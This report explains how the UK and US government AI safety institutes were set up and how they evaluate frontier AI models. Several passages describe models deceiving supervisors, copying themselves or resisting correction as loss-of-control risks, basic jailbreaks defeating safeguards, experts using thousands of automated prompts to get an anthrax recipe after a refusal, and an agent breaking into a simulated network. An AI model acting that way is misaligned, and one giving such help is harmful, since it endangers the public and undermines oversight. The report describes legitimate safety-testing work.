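# How government AI safety institutes learn to test AI models: the UK and US experience

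## What the institutes are and what they test

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most capable AI models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, to learn what harm they could do or help people do. The United Kingdom and the United States each announced one in November 2023, and several other countries followed. The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The US institute is a centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. It has had three names. This report uses CAISI, the acronym of the second (Center for AI Standards and Innovation), throughout.

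The institutes mainly run evaluations, which are planned tests of what an AI model can do or how well its protections hold. The company that built the model decides when to release it. An institute has no power to block the release and can only report its findings to the company and to its own government.

### Why governments wanted tests of their own

Before 2023, ministers who wanted to know whether a new AI model could help someone make a weapon had little to rely on except the developer's own account. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government paper that set out AISI's purpose, raised several concerns about this. Few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems. Most evaluations took place inside the leading AI companies, which followed no common standard of quality, and nobody outside could verify the results.

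Even a developer that tests in good faith can feel commercial pressure to finish. Governments also cannot compare models from two developers that test in different ways.

National security was a separate reason for governments to test models, and it would hold even if every developer were fully transparent. A tester may need information that states keep secret to judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen or malware would help an attacker. The UK government concluded in a paper that only governments could run such tests. That is perhaps too strong, since the same paper also expected the work to draw heavily on experts outside government.

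Governments already test some other products in this way. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) draws a comparison with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which puts dummies in cars, crashes the cars into walls and shares the data with the public. Nothing similar existed for AI models. AISI's stated mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, a more modest aim than making the technology safe, and one that a small team of testers could plausibly pursue.

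### How the two bodies began

The UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. The taskforce's chair recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that when he arrived in June 2023, the department had only one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, the Secretary of State's adviser on AI policy.

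In November 2023 the UK government hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration on AI safety. Eleven countries and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, also agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. This second agreement mattered more for testing, because AISI could not test an unreleased model unless the company shared it. The government also asked the institute to research how to make AI safer and to pass information between companies, governments and the public.

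The US AI Safety Institute was set up inside NIST. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) recounts that NIST dates from 1901, keeps the country's official time with atomic clocks and is widely known for its work on data encryption standards. President Biden issued an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI in 2023, and his administration announced the institute that November. NIST brought long experience of measurement but not the powers of a regulator, and the standards that its AI centre helps industry to write are voluntary.

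Japan set up a similar body in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues called the UK, US and Japanese institutes the "first wave" and found that all three were technical bodies within government, had a clear mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and could not regulate. Singapore gave the role to its existing Digital Trust Centre, and Canada announced an institute of its own. The EU's AI Office also evaluates models but, unlike the others, it enforces the EU's AI law. Araujo and colleagues were describing the position in 2024, when critics already had doubts, including that the institutes duplicated existing standards bodies or were too close to the companies they tested.

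### Later names and remits

Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, and the US institute's remit changed too. The U.S. Department of Commerce called the renamed centre "pro-innovation, pro-science" in the title of its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. SSTI, a US nonprofit that follows technology policy, reported that the centre would be industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research.

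The second American change looks more like a change of vocabulary. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Agencies are now to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The centre's acronym gained an S and became CAISSI. The new name was in use by 12 October, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report about the centre's senior staff. But the list of tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens much as the 2025 list did, with "SI" in place of "AI".

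| Date | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2025 | The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute | AI Security Institute |
| 3 June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a new emphasis on serving industry | U.S. Department of Commerce; SSTI |
| 29 May 2026 | NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium, a separate group of outside partners, becomes the AI Consortium | The National |
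| 29 September 2026 | President Trump orders federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" | The White House |
| By 12 October 2026 | CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | CNA |

By late 2026 the two institutes' remits partly overlapped. Both test whether AI models can help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. CAISI also assesses foreign AI systems, including whether a model contains a backdoor (a hidden way in for whoever planted it), and represents American interests against foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome. That last task is an odd one to combine with testing, because it gives an organization that measures AI systems a position to defend.

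AISI's original scope covered a wider range of harms. The 2023 paper listed "dual-use capabilities", which are skills that can serve good or bad purposes, such as chemistry or finding flaws in software. It also listed effects on society, such as bias and manipulation, and the strength of a system's own protections. Finally, it included loss of control, meaning signs that a model could deceive the people who supervise it, copy itself to other computers or resist attempts to correct it. The paper already put both safety and security within AISI's scope, so the 2025 name change does not by itself show that the tests changed.

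### The main kinds of test

No single test covers all this, so AISI runs sets of different kinds of tests that together give a picture of one model. *Our First Year*, which Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 as AISI's director and chief technology officer, calls these sets "suites". By then AISI had evaluated 16 models.

The quickest test is an automated question set. A program puts hundreds of questions to the model, marks the answers and reports a score. For example, an evaluator might ask several hundred questions about laboratory chemistry to see whether a model can answer roughly what a trained chemist can. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark, and evaluators can easily reuse it on every new model. CAISI has also worked with outside firms on benchmarks. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, which should help government agencies judge chemistry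 risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A good score is evidence of knowledge, but much weaker evidence that the model, or a person using it, could put that knowledge into practice.

Agent tasks address that second question. An agent is a model running inside software that lets it use tools and take many steps towards a goal. The evaluator gives the agent a task and checks whether it completes it. AISI was already turning to such tasks in May 2024. Until then it had worried mostly about models that worked like an uncensored search engine, but it expected that agents might soon help attackers carry out an attack as well as learn how.

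AISI spent five months designing, building and securing "Zero Energy", a simulation of the computer network of a fictional company with valuable research to steal. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in just over five hours without human help, and that the test had been beaten the first time it was used (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally block help with attacks, so the result does not show that the same model would get through a well-defended company's security. AISI nevertheless called its findings a lower bound on what the models can do. The models had carried out original security research of a kind AISI had not seen before, so it suspected that they could do more than the test had shown.

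In expert red teaming, an expert on a threat works directly with the model. A virologist might spend an afternoon posing as a malicious student, press on every vague answer, and then judge how much the conversation would have helped a real one. The expert can follow up on a surprising reply, which isn't possible with a fixed list of questions. But two experts may question the model differently and reach different conclusions.

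All of these tests measure the model, but a government may care more about the person using it. An uplift study compares people who have AI help with people who don't, on the same task. The evaluator could take a group of novices, let a random half use the model, and count how many in each half complete a laboratory procedure. If both halves do equally well, the model has made no measurable difference to these people on this task, however impressive its answers. Ilott and Leung liken the method to a randomised controlled trial in medicine and give novices and computer science undergraduates as examples of participants.

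In safeguard tests, evaluators try to get past the measures that stop a released model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse them. In April 2024 AISI tested publicly available models this way and found that even basic "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, could defeat the protections. Such findings are most useful alongside a capability test, because weak safeguards may do little harm on a model that lacks dangerous knowledge, while the safety of a very capable model may depend entirely on its safeguards.

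### What was missing at the start

Ilott and Leung wrote that when AISI began, "there was no playbook". Writing test questions was only part of the difficulty, because several things needed to interpret the results did not yet exist.

There were no agreed risk thresholds, which are results set in advance at which a developer or government must act. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed that models should not have certain capabilities, such as helping with chemical and biological weapons or evading human oversight, without suitable protections. Six months later, AISI was still working with industry and other governments on the specific thresholds. Until these exist, an evaluator can report that a new model scores higher than the last one, but has no agreed basis for saying that the score is too high.

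To interpret a score, testers also need a human baseline, the result that people of known skill get on the same task. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of a set of hacking problems. If professionals solve 95 per cent in an hour, the model is a capable assistant, but if they solve 20 per cent in a week, a minister should hear about it the same day. A newly written task has no baseline, so for every new test someone had to find suitable experts and have them attempt it.

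There was also no profession of evaluators to do these jobs. A food inspector or a bank examiner joins an occupation with training, manuals and senior colleagues who have seen most problems before. The few people who had evaluated advanced models in 2023 worked mostly for the companies that made them, and the institutes had to work out their methods as they went. In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even in a case as simple as booking a flight. He pointed out that the final booking can look fine when checked even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way.

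A record of which test results predict harm was the hardest thing to supply. Engineers can compare crash tests with many years of real crashes and drop the tests that mislead. The institutes had no comparable history to check their tests against, since ChatGPT was less than a year old when the Bletchley summit met. More years of data may not fully solve this problem. AISI noted in 2024 that many risks come from the setting in which people use a model and not from the model alone. The same test score could therefore go with very different amounts of harm.

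### Why AISI does not certify models

These gaps help to explain why AISI has, from the beginning, declined to certify any model as safe. The 2023 paper ruled out designating systems as "safe" and warned that evaluations may fail to find the limits of what a model can do. A year later, Ilott and Leung wrote that the tests are not "government safety certificates". The reasoning is sound, because an agent that breaks into a test network shows that it can, but a failure shows only that it did not manage it with the tools and time the evaluators allowed, and a better attempt next month might succeed.

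A certificate would also need legal authority. In 2024 the government planned to establish AISI in law, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute still has no legal power to make companies share their models.

AISI can still warn a government. In November 2026 it wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that it believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was "highly uncertain". AISI added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

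## Why practise before an emergency

A government that waits until an AI model causes serious alarm before building a testing body will have little time to hire people, negotiate access to the model, build tests or earn trust. Waiting would save money, and better tools might be available by then. Extra money can also speed up some of the work in an emergency, but evaluators learn much of their skill only by doing evaluations. To have that skill in an emergency, a testing body has to run real evaluations earlier, while little depends on them.

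### What an emergency leaves no time for

Suppose a developer tells a government that its new model may help people make a pathogen more dangerous, and that it plans to release the model in three weeks. To check, the government needs biologists and engineers with security clearance, a developer willing to hand over the model before release, tasks that human experts have already attempted, and a computer system secure enough for the tests. Ministers also have to believe the results, which is hard if they have never seen the testers' work.

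The UK assembled its team fairly quickly by government standards. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it grew from a single AI researcher in mid-2023 to more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. That still took most of a year, even with the Prime Minister driving the policy. Some delays are hard to shorten even with more money. Peter Wallich, formerly a senior AI risk adviser at AISI, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that long security clearance processes can keep experts who have not lived in the UK for long from sharing what they know in classified settings.

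Governments also need tests in place before a dangerous model exists. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that they need to know when to step in before anyone develops a catastrophically dangerous system, and before AI can automate AI research. It adds that threat modelling, which means working out who could do harm with a model and by what steps, is still at an early stage, and that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. A government in a hurry could therefore not rely on finding a finished test.

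Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued much of this case in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, two years before AISI existed. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at the AI company Anthropic. They thought governments' usual way of learning about AI, convening some experts when a question arose, was too slow and haphazard. They predicted that if governments had no standing ability to measure AI systems, new products would keep surprising policymakers and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

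They also distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something at one time, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to detect changes. A body that tests its first model during a crisis gets a score but has no earlier scores from the same test to compare it with.

They advised starting with small pilot projects, each meeting a clear need of a specific part of government, and keeping the core of the work in-house. But they imagined governments testing products that any customer could buy, and said explicitly that they were not asking for privileged access to companies' systems. Their paper therefore supports early practice in general, but the case for testing unreleased models needs further arguments.

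### Why the skill comes from the work

Some of an evaluator's knowledge is tacit, meaning that they can use it but can't write all of it down. If a model fails a hacking task, for example, a new evaluator might simply record the failure, while an experienced one might read through the record of the attempt, see that a tool crashed at the third step, repair it and run the task again. A manual can include instructions to look for crashed tools, but it can't list every odd thing that might go wrong with the next model.

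In the best-known theory of this kind of improvement, the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that people learn from experience, by trying to solve problems as they work (*The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, 1962). One of his examples was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour of labour rose by close to 2 per cent a year for 15 years without new investment.

Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, stresses that in Arrow's theory learning comes from solving new problems, not from repeating old ones. An institute should therefore expect to learn less each time it runs the same question set on a new model, and to learn more if it keeps trying new kinds of test. Economists took up Arrow's idea with great interest, but according to NASA (2013), the managers who ran training inside organisations mostly did not, and kept to a more limited kind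 of learning.

A government without testing experience of its own would find it hard to buy the skill from contractors or rely on developers' own results. Cohen and Levinthal's 1990 paper *Absorptive Capacity* uses the term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it, and argues that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about the subject. A ministry that has never run an uplift study will struggle to spot a weak one in a developer's report. Whittlestone and Clark accepted that outside specialists could do part of the work, provided that government set the objectives and could see how the specialists did it.

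### The learning curve

Economists and engineers describe learning by doing with a curve. Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the first version in 1936 after plotting how the cost of an aeroplane fell as a factory built more of them. In its common form:

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−b)

The exponent b sets how fast the cost falls. On an "80 per cent curve", b is about 0.32, so each doubling of the number built cuts the unit cost to 80 per cent of what it was.

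In an invented example, a body's first evaluation of a model takes 100 staff-days. On an 80 per cent curve, the second takes 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51. A team of ten would need two working weeks for the first and about one week for the eighth. If a developer allowed only one week before release, a team on its eighth evaluation could just about finish, while one on its first would be halfway through.

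The 80 per cent figure comes from aircraft, not AI testing. Geanakoplos gives an exponent of one third for Wright's formula, or about 79 per cent for each doubling. Wright's original hypothesis concerned the average labour cost of all the aircraft built so far, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*. On that definition, if the first evaluation took 100 staff-days, the second would take 60, making the average 80.

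Wright's reasons for the fall are useful for anyone planning a testing body. Mishina quotes them in *Learning by New Experiences*: workers become more proficient, fewer changes disrupt them, the time spent setting up machines is spread over more units, and better tools and standard procedures let less skilled people do the work. Only the first is skill in the ordinary sense. For an evaluator, setting up includes agreeing terms with a company, building a secure system and writing the software that runs the tests. AISI released its own testing software, Inspect, to the public in May 2024. A body that has done this work once can reuse much of it in an emergency, even if some of its first evaluators have left.

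### How far the evidence supports it

Much of the best evidence comes from wartime factories. Mishina studied Boeing's Seattle plant, which built the B-17 bomber. The five aircraft delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the average was 15,316. In a simple learning curve fitted to the data, the hours per aircraft fall by about 28 per cent each time the total number built doubles.

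But Mishina warned against attributing all of this to learning. Over most of the period the plant was also building more aircraft each month, and a bigger operation can divide up its work more efficiently. Total experience and monthly output rose together, so the statistics can't easily separate their effects. The same problem would affect any attempt to measure learning at AISI, where the team grew as it gained experience.

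*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) separates some of the causes of falling costs. In peacetime, lower costs can raise sales, so producers may gain experience because their product got cheaper, instead of the other way round. During the Second World War, demand depended largely on military needs. US production rose quickly and then fell, which helped distinguish the effects of experience, current output and the passage of time. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, yet the hours needed to build each vehicle kept falling.

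Lafond and colleagues studied data that included more than 500 military products. Across the data, they attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience with the product and to a general trend over time. If AI testing is similar, a government that waits would still benefit as tools and methods improved, but it would miss the improvement that comes from its own experience.

The size of the effect also varied widely between products, and the data could not show whether it came from practice itself or from something that grew alongside practice, such as research. Lafond and colleagues also describe earlier work on wartime shipbuilding in which the rate of improvement differed more between yards than between types of ship, which suggests that good management mattered a lot. Practice probably does make an organisation better, but neither 80 per cent nor any other rate is a sound basis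 for planning a testing body.

### Forgetting and staff turnover

The simple learning curve assumes that an organisation keeps everything it learns. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, compared data from several organisations and found that knowledge gained through production depreciated rapidly. An organisation's total past output therefore greatly overstated what it still knew. Their best-known case was the US wartime shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships.

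The rate of forgetting is disputed. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the US National Archives and found much less forgetting than earlier studies had.

Even a modest rate matters over time. Let δ be the share of know-how that survives from one month to the next, and suppose that a body runs one evaluation a month and gains one unit of know-how from each. Next month's stock is then δ times this month's, plus one. The stock stops growing when the monthly loss equals the monthly gain, which happens at:

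stock = 1 / (1 − δ)

If 95 per cent survives each month, the stock settles at 20. If 80 per cent survives, it settles at 5, however many years the body has worked. The table uses these stocks in place of n in the earlier example. Both are only illustrations.

| Share surviving each month | Share left after a year | Settled stock | Staff-days per evaluation | Staff-days after a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
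| 95% | 54% | 20 | 38 | 42 |
| 80% | 7% | 5 | 60 | 92 |

If a body forgets quickly, its routine evaluations take more than 50% longer, and after six months without an evaluation, the next one takes nearly the 100 staff-days that its first one took. Such a body therefore gains little from a burst of practice followed by a long gap, and would do better to spread the same number of evaluations over the year.

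The shipyard evidence does not directly support reading δ as the share of staff who stay. Argote and colleagues examined hiring and firing in the yards and found that neither contributed significantly to the results. A shipyard can keep much of its knowledge in its tools, layout and procedures, and thousands of people may know the same job. A testing institute is more exposed to departures, because in a team of 30 researchers, one person may have designed all the virology tasks and be the only one who remembers why the scoring works as it does. If that person goes to an AI company, the institute loses more than a thirtieth of its knowledge.

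Knowledge need not leave with the people who first acquired it. An institute can put two people on every kind of test, keep full records of failed attempts as well as final scores, and occasionally have someone who did not build a test run it. Lafond and colleagues mention a study of a car plant in which workers on one shift passed what they had learned to those on another.

Know-how can also go out of date even if an institute keeps all its staff. What they learned from testing last year's chatbots may be of little use in testing this year's agents.

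### Parallels from other parts of government

The B-17 is an example of practising early. Boeing built the first version in 1935, and it crashed during its first official test flight. The US Army still gave Boeing a contract for 13 test aircraft. By Mishina's count, Boeing had built 134 B-17s, more or less prototypes, before it began the mass-produced version. When the government suddenly wanted bombers in 1940, the B-17 was one of the few proven designs it could order. Even then, 14 months passed between the letter of intent for 512 aircraft in July 1940 and the first five deliveries.

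NIST's work on facial recognition is an example closer to AI. In 2019 NIST published an evaluation of more than a hundred facial recognition systems, which found large differences in how well they worked for different groups of people. Whittlestone and Clark point out that Gender Shades, an influential academic audit of such systems from 2018, had built on a dataset and methods that NIST developed. NIST's earlier work had made it easier for others to find the problem and for NIST to measure it.

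The British case fits the argument less well. The UK government modelled its 2023 AI taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which succeeded within months despite being created during an emergency. The government set up the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic was already under way, and the country gave its first vaccinations that December.

The Vaccine Taskforce built on existing vaccine science. Researchers at Oxford had already been working on a vaccine for MERS, a related disease, using the technology they then applied to Covid-19. The taskforce could also draw on drug companies, an experienced regulator and a long-established method for clinical trials. It organised and paid for skills that many people had spent years acquiring. Evaluators of advanced AI had much less to draw on in 2023, so the taskforce's success is weak evidence that a government could improvise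 AI testing in the same way.

A rehearsal helps only if someone is responsible for fixing the weaknesses it reveals. In October 2016, more than three years before Covid-19, the UK government rehearsed its response to a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The exercise report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not meet the extreme demands of such a pandemic. In its first report, published in 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the government had failed to learn enough from past exercises. Whittlestone and Clark had a similar worry, that a measurement body would have no real connection to the parts of government that make decisions. This is partly why they wanted each pilot project to have an identified official waiting for the results.

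### Objections to early practice

People learn from practice when they find out whether they were right, but evaluators often don't. A recording can show that a model did something dangerous in a test, but a low-risk finding is harder to confirm. If no disaster follows, the finding may have been correct, or perhaps nobody tried to misuse the model. Levitt and March's 1988 review *Organizational Learning* uses the term "superstitious learning" for cases in which an organisation feels sure that it has learned what works but has misunderstood the link between its actions and the results. An institute that has rated ten models low-risk without a disaster could easily make this mistake.

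Practice quickly shows a team whether it finished on time, whether colleagues get the same score when they repeat the test, and whether a better attempt gets higher performance from the model. Evaluators can also write down what they expect a model to do before they test it, so that a surprise, such as a model solving AISI's hard cyber range the first time anyone used it, corrects their expectations at once.

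More evidence becomes available after release. Wallich says some risks only surface once companies and government agencies are using a system, and in 2023 the UK government planned to draw on usage data and incident reports to study effects on society. All this should make evaluations faster and more consistent. It will do less to improve judgements about how likely real-world harm is, so the objection still holds on that point.

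Practice may also make an institute too attached to old tests. Levitt and March described a "competency trap", in which an organisation does well enough with an inferior method that it never gains enough experience with a better one. On the earlier learning-curve figures, an old test would take 51 staff-days on its eighth run and a new one would take 100 on its first, so a manager with a deadline will be inclined to choose the old test even if it no longer suits the latest models.

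An institute can guard against this by setting aside staff time for new tests and deciding in advance what result would lead it to retire an old one. It wouldn't have to start from nothing each time, though it's uncertain how much experience would carry over from one test to the next. Lafond and colleagues cite one study in which experience carried over between two generations of Lockheed airliners, and another in which it carried over for only two of seven types of memory chip.

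A country could instead let the UK and the US practise and copy them later. Published tests and free software make this more attractive than it was in 2023, and a small country might reasonably borrow most of its methods, but it would still need people who could use them. According to Lafond and colleagues' summary, Argote and colleagues found that Liberty shipyards gained only mild benefits from other yards' experience.

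Ministers should worry most about the objection that early testing gives false assurance. Early tests are crude, but a minister who hears that government experts have tested a model may assume it is safe. One answer is AISI's refusal to certify models. Its founding paper also promised to research the limits of its evaluations and communicate them clearly. But such caveats can easily be lost by the time a technical report's findings reach a minister's speech.

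A more practical safeguard is to practise where a mistake can do little damage. AISI's April 2024 tests met this condition because the models were already public and no release decision depended on the results. A falsely reassuring finding could still have misled someone, but it could not have contributed to the release of a dangerous new model.

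## Setting up the body: mandate, staff and money

A government that decides to practise early must first choose which organisation will host its testers. That choice largely determines what the government can pay them, how fast it can hire them, which secrets they may see and how easily their director can reach a minister. The UK and the US chose differently in 2023. By 2026 the British institute had several times the money and staff of the American one.

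### Choosing a host

The UK set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) inside a ministry but tried to give it more freedom than a normal ministry team. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, described the aim in AISI's 2024 progress report as "a startup inside the government". AISI appointed established scientists as research directors and planned an office in San Francisco, where many of the people it wanted to hire lived. Its advisory board included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser.

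A minister can create such a unit without a new law, and its leaders can work close to the centre of government. In July 2026 AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But a ministry unit depends on the continued interest of ministers, who usually also want the AI industry to grow. The package that gave AISI more money in October 2026 also put another £60 million into a fund that invests in British AI companies, as HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) shows.

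The US housed its institute in NIST, a standards agency. NIST had expertise in measurement, and companies had little reason to fear a body that couldn't fine them. In its summary of a 2026 bill on CAISI, the House Science Committee still listed NIST's nonregulatory role as something to preserve.

Problems at the host agency also affect a small unit. In 2026 CyberScoop reported that NIST had lost more than 700 positions since President Trump took office in 2025. Its Information Technology Laboratory, which also works on AI, had lost about 89 people and had 289 left. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth. That could make the department an awkward place for a body that may have to report that an American company's best product is dangerous.

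The European Union gave the job to a regulator, the AI Office. A regulator can demand what a voluntary tester has to request, and it can issue an order directly after a bad test result. But companies are likely to treat every conversation with a regulator as possible evidence. A developer that notices something odd in its model a week before release might ask a testing body for a second opinion, but it would probably consult its lawyers before telling a regulator. A regulator's testers also need findings that would hold up in court, which leaves them less time to try new methods.

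A separate agency could set its own pay and publish without a parent department's approval. But creating one would usually take an act of Parliament or Congress, and it would need its own lawyers, payroll and secure buildings, which is a lot for a staff of a hundred to manage.

American lawmakers have considered moving CAISI out of NIST. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would do so but keep the centre in the Commerce Department. CAISI would license and oversee private auditors. Each leading developer would need an auditor but wouldn't have to follow its advice. Transformer's sources said that some lawmakers had also discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State. Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, War has expertise in military use, and State has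 expertise in diplomacy. Transformer did not expect any move soon.

A rival bill would give mandatory reviews of new models to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA already has cleared staff and secure computers. But outside scientists could rarely check its methods, and it would struggle to hire the foreign researchers that AISI has drawn on.

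A ministry unit is probably the best choice for a government starting from nothing, mainly because it is the quickest to set up. It would need exemptions from normal pay rules and a working link to an intelligence agency. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one case, AISI, which had so much more money than CAISI that its results can't show how much the host institution mattered.

### Mandate and legal footing

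A founder also has to decide how much the body should do. In May 2026 AISI was focusing on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. CAISI has more to do with fewer people. NIST says on its recruitment page that President Trump's AI Action Plan gave the centre seventeen tasks, including security research, analysis of global competition and coordination between agencies.

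CAISI's work is also balanced differently. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre. Two concerned the adoption of AI, at home and abroad, and a third concerned competition with China. The other two were the secure deployment of American AI and its protection from adversaries. Each may be worth doing, but a centre with about thirty staff and all these duties has few people left to test a new model on short notice. A new body needs a mandate narrow enough that its director can turn work away.

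The UK and US governments created their institutes by executive decision, without waiting for legislation. But a government can rename, redirect or close such a body just as easily. In the US, supporters of establishing the institute by statute also argue that the added stability would attract better staff.

The main attempt at one is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which Obernolte sponsored. The committee's text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would largely write CAISI's present role into law:

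- **Location:** The centre would stay in NIST under yet another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The Commerce Secretary could study whether to move it elsewhere in the department or make it an agency of its own, but would not have to.
- **Testing:** Companies could sign voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified evaluations. The centre would also assess models from foreign adversaries.
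- **Limits on power:** The director would have no authority to make or enforce rules. No American government, federal, state or local, could use what a company shared to regulate the related activity.
- **A place in decisions:** The White House would have to include the director in any process between agencies on AI policy. The director could also send assessments straight to the National Security Council.
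- **Money and duration:** The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, and the section would expire five years after enactment.

The limits on regulation make it safer for a company to be candid. They also mean that if the centre learned from a company's files that its safeguards did not work, a regulator would have to establish this some other way.

The bill would not have prevented the worst of CAISI's recent instability either. It would require the Commerce Department to appoint a qualified director, but it gives the director no fixed term or protection against dismissal. Congress would also have to appropriate the money separately, because the bill only authorises spending.

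Obernolte introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, and the committee approved it a week later, according to the bill tracker in AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the vote was unanimous. The bill had not reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte hoped to combine it with related bills for a vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

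In late November Obernolte still hoped to pass the legislation before the new House meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to start again. Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). That need not hurt CAISI, since Democrats on the committee voted for the bill too. Most Democrats oppose a part of the original package that would override many state AI laws, and this has been the bigger obstacle.

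A government should set up the body by ministerial decision, then seek a statute for the few things that only a statute can give, such as a director whom ministers cannot dismiss at will, protection for companies' secrets and, if the government wants it, a right of access to models. A law that only describes what the body already does adds less than it seems to.

### Finding the staff

Even one kind of test needs staff with different expertise. To test whether a chatbot will help someone make a toxin, for example, an institute needs a biologist to write the questions and judge whether the answers would work. A machine-learning researcher looks for ways to draw out more of the model's capabilities, and a software engineer builds the system that runs each attempt thousands of times. Security staff protect the questions and answers, which may be dangerous. Someone who knows government has to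 agree terms with the company that developed the chatbot and explain the result to a minister.

The Star reports that four experts at AISI asked a chatbot how to make anthrax and it refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. A team of biologists without engineers would probably have stopped at the refusal.

In May 2026, AISI had roughly 100 employees, who came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, is a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. CAISI is much smaller but also has well-known specialists. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led work at OpenAI on alignment, or making models do what people intend.

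Neither institute can match what AI companies pay. Apart from senior leaders, AISI staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, about $195,000. That is high for the British government, but many AISI staff turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies. H.R. 9363 would let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 experts for CAISI outside the normal federal rules, with pay capped at the Vice President's salary. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit of 15 but withdrew it, admitting that nobody yet knew the right number.

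Both governments therefore rely partly on what some AISI staff call a "tour of duty", a few years of public service between other jobs. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that CAISI should recruit talented people this way and that doing so would take money. CAISI also takes guest researchers and works with non-profit groups. In November a House Republican proposed a similar pilot to bring specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies into CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

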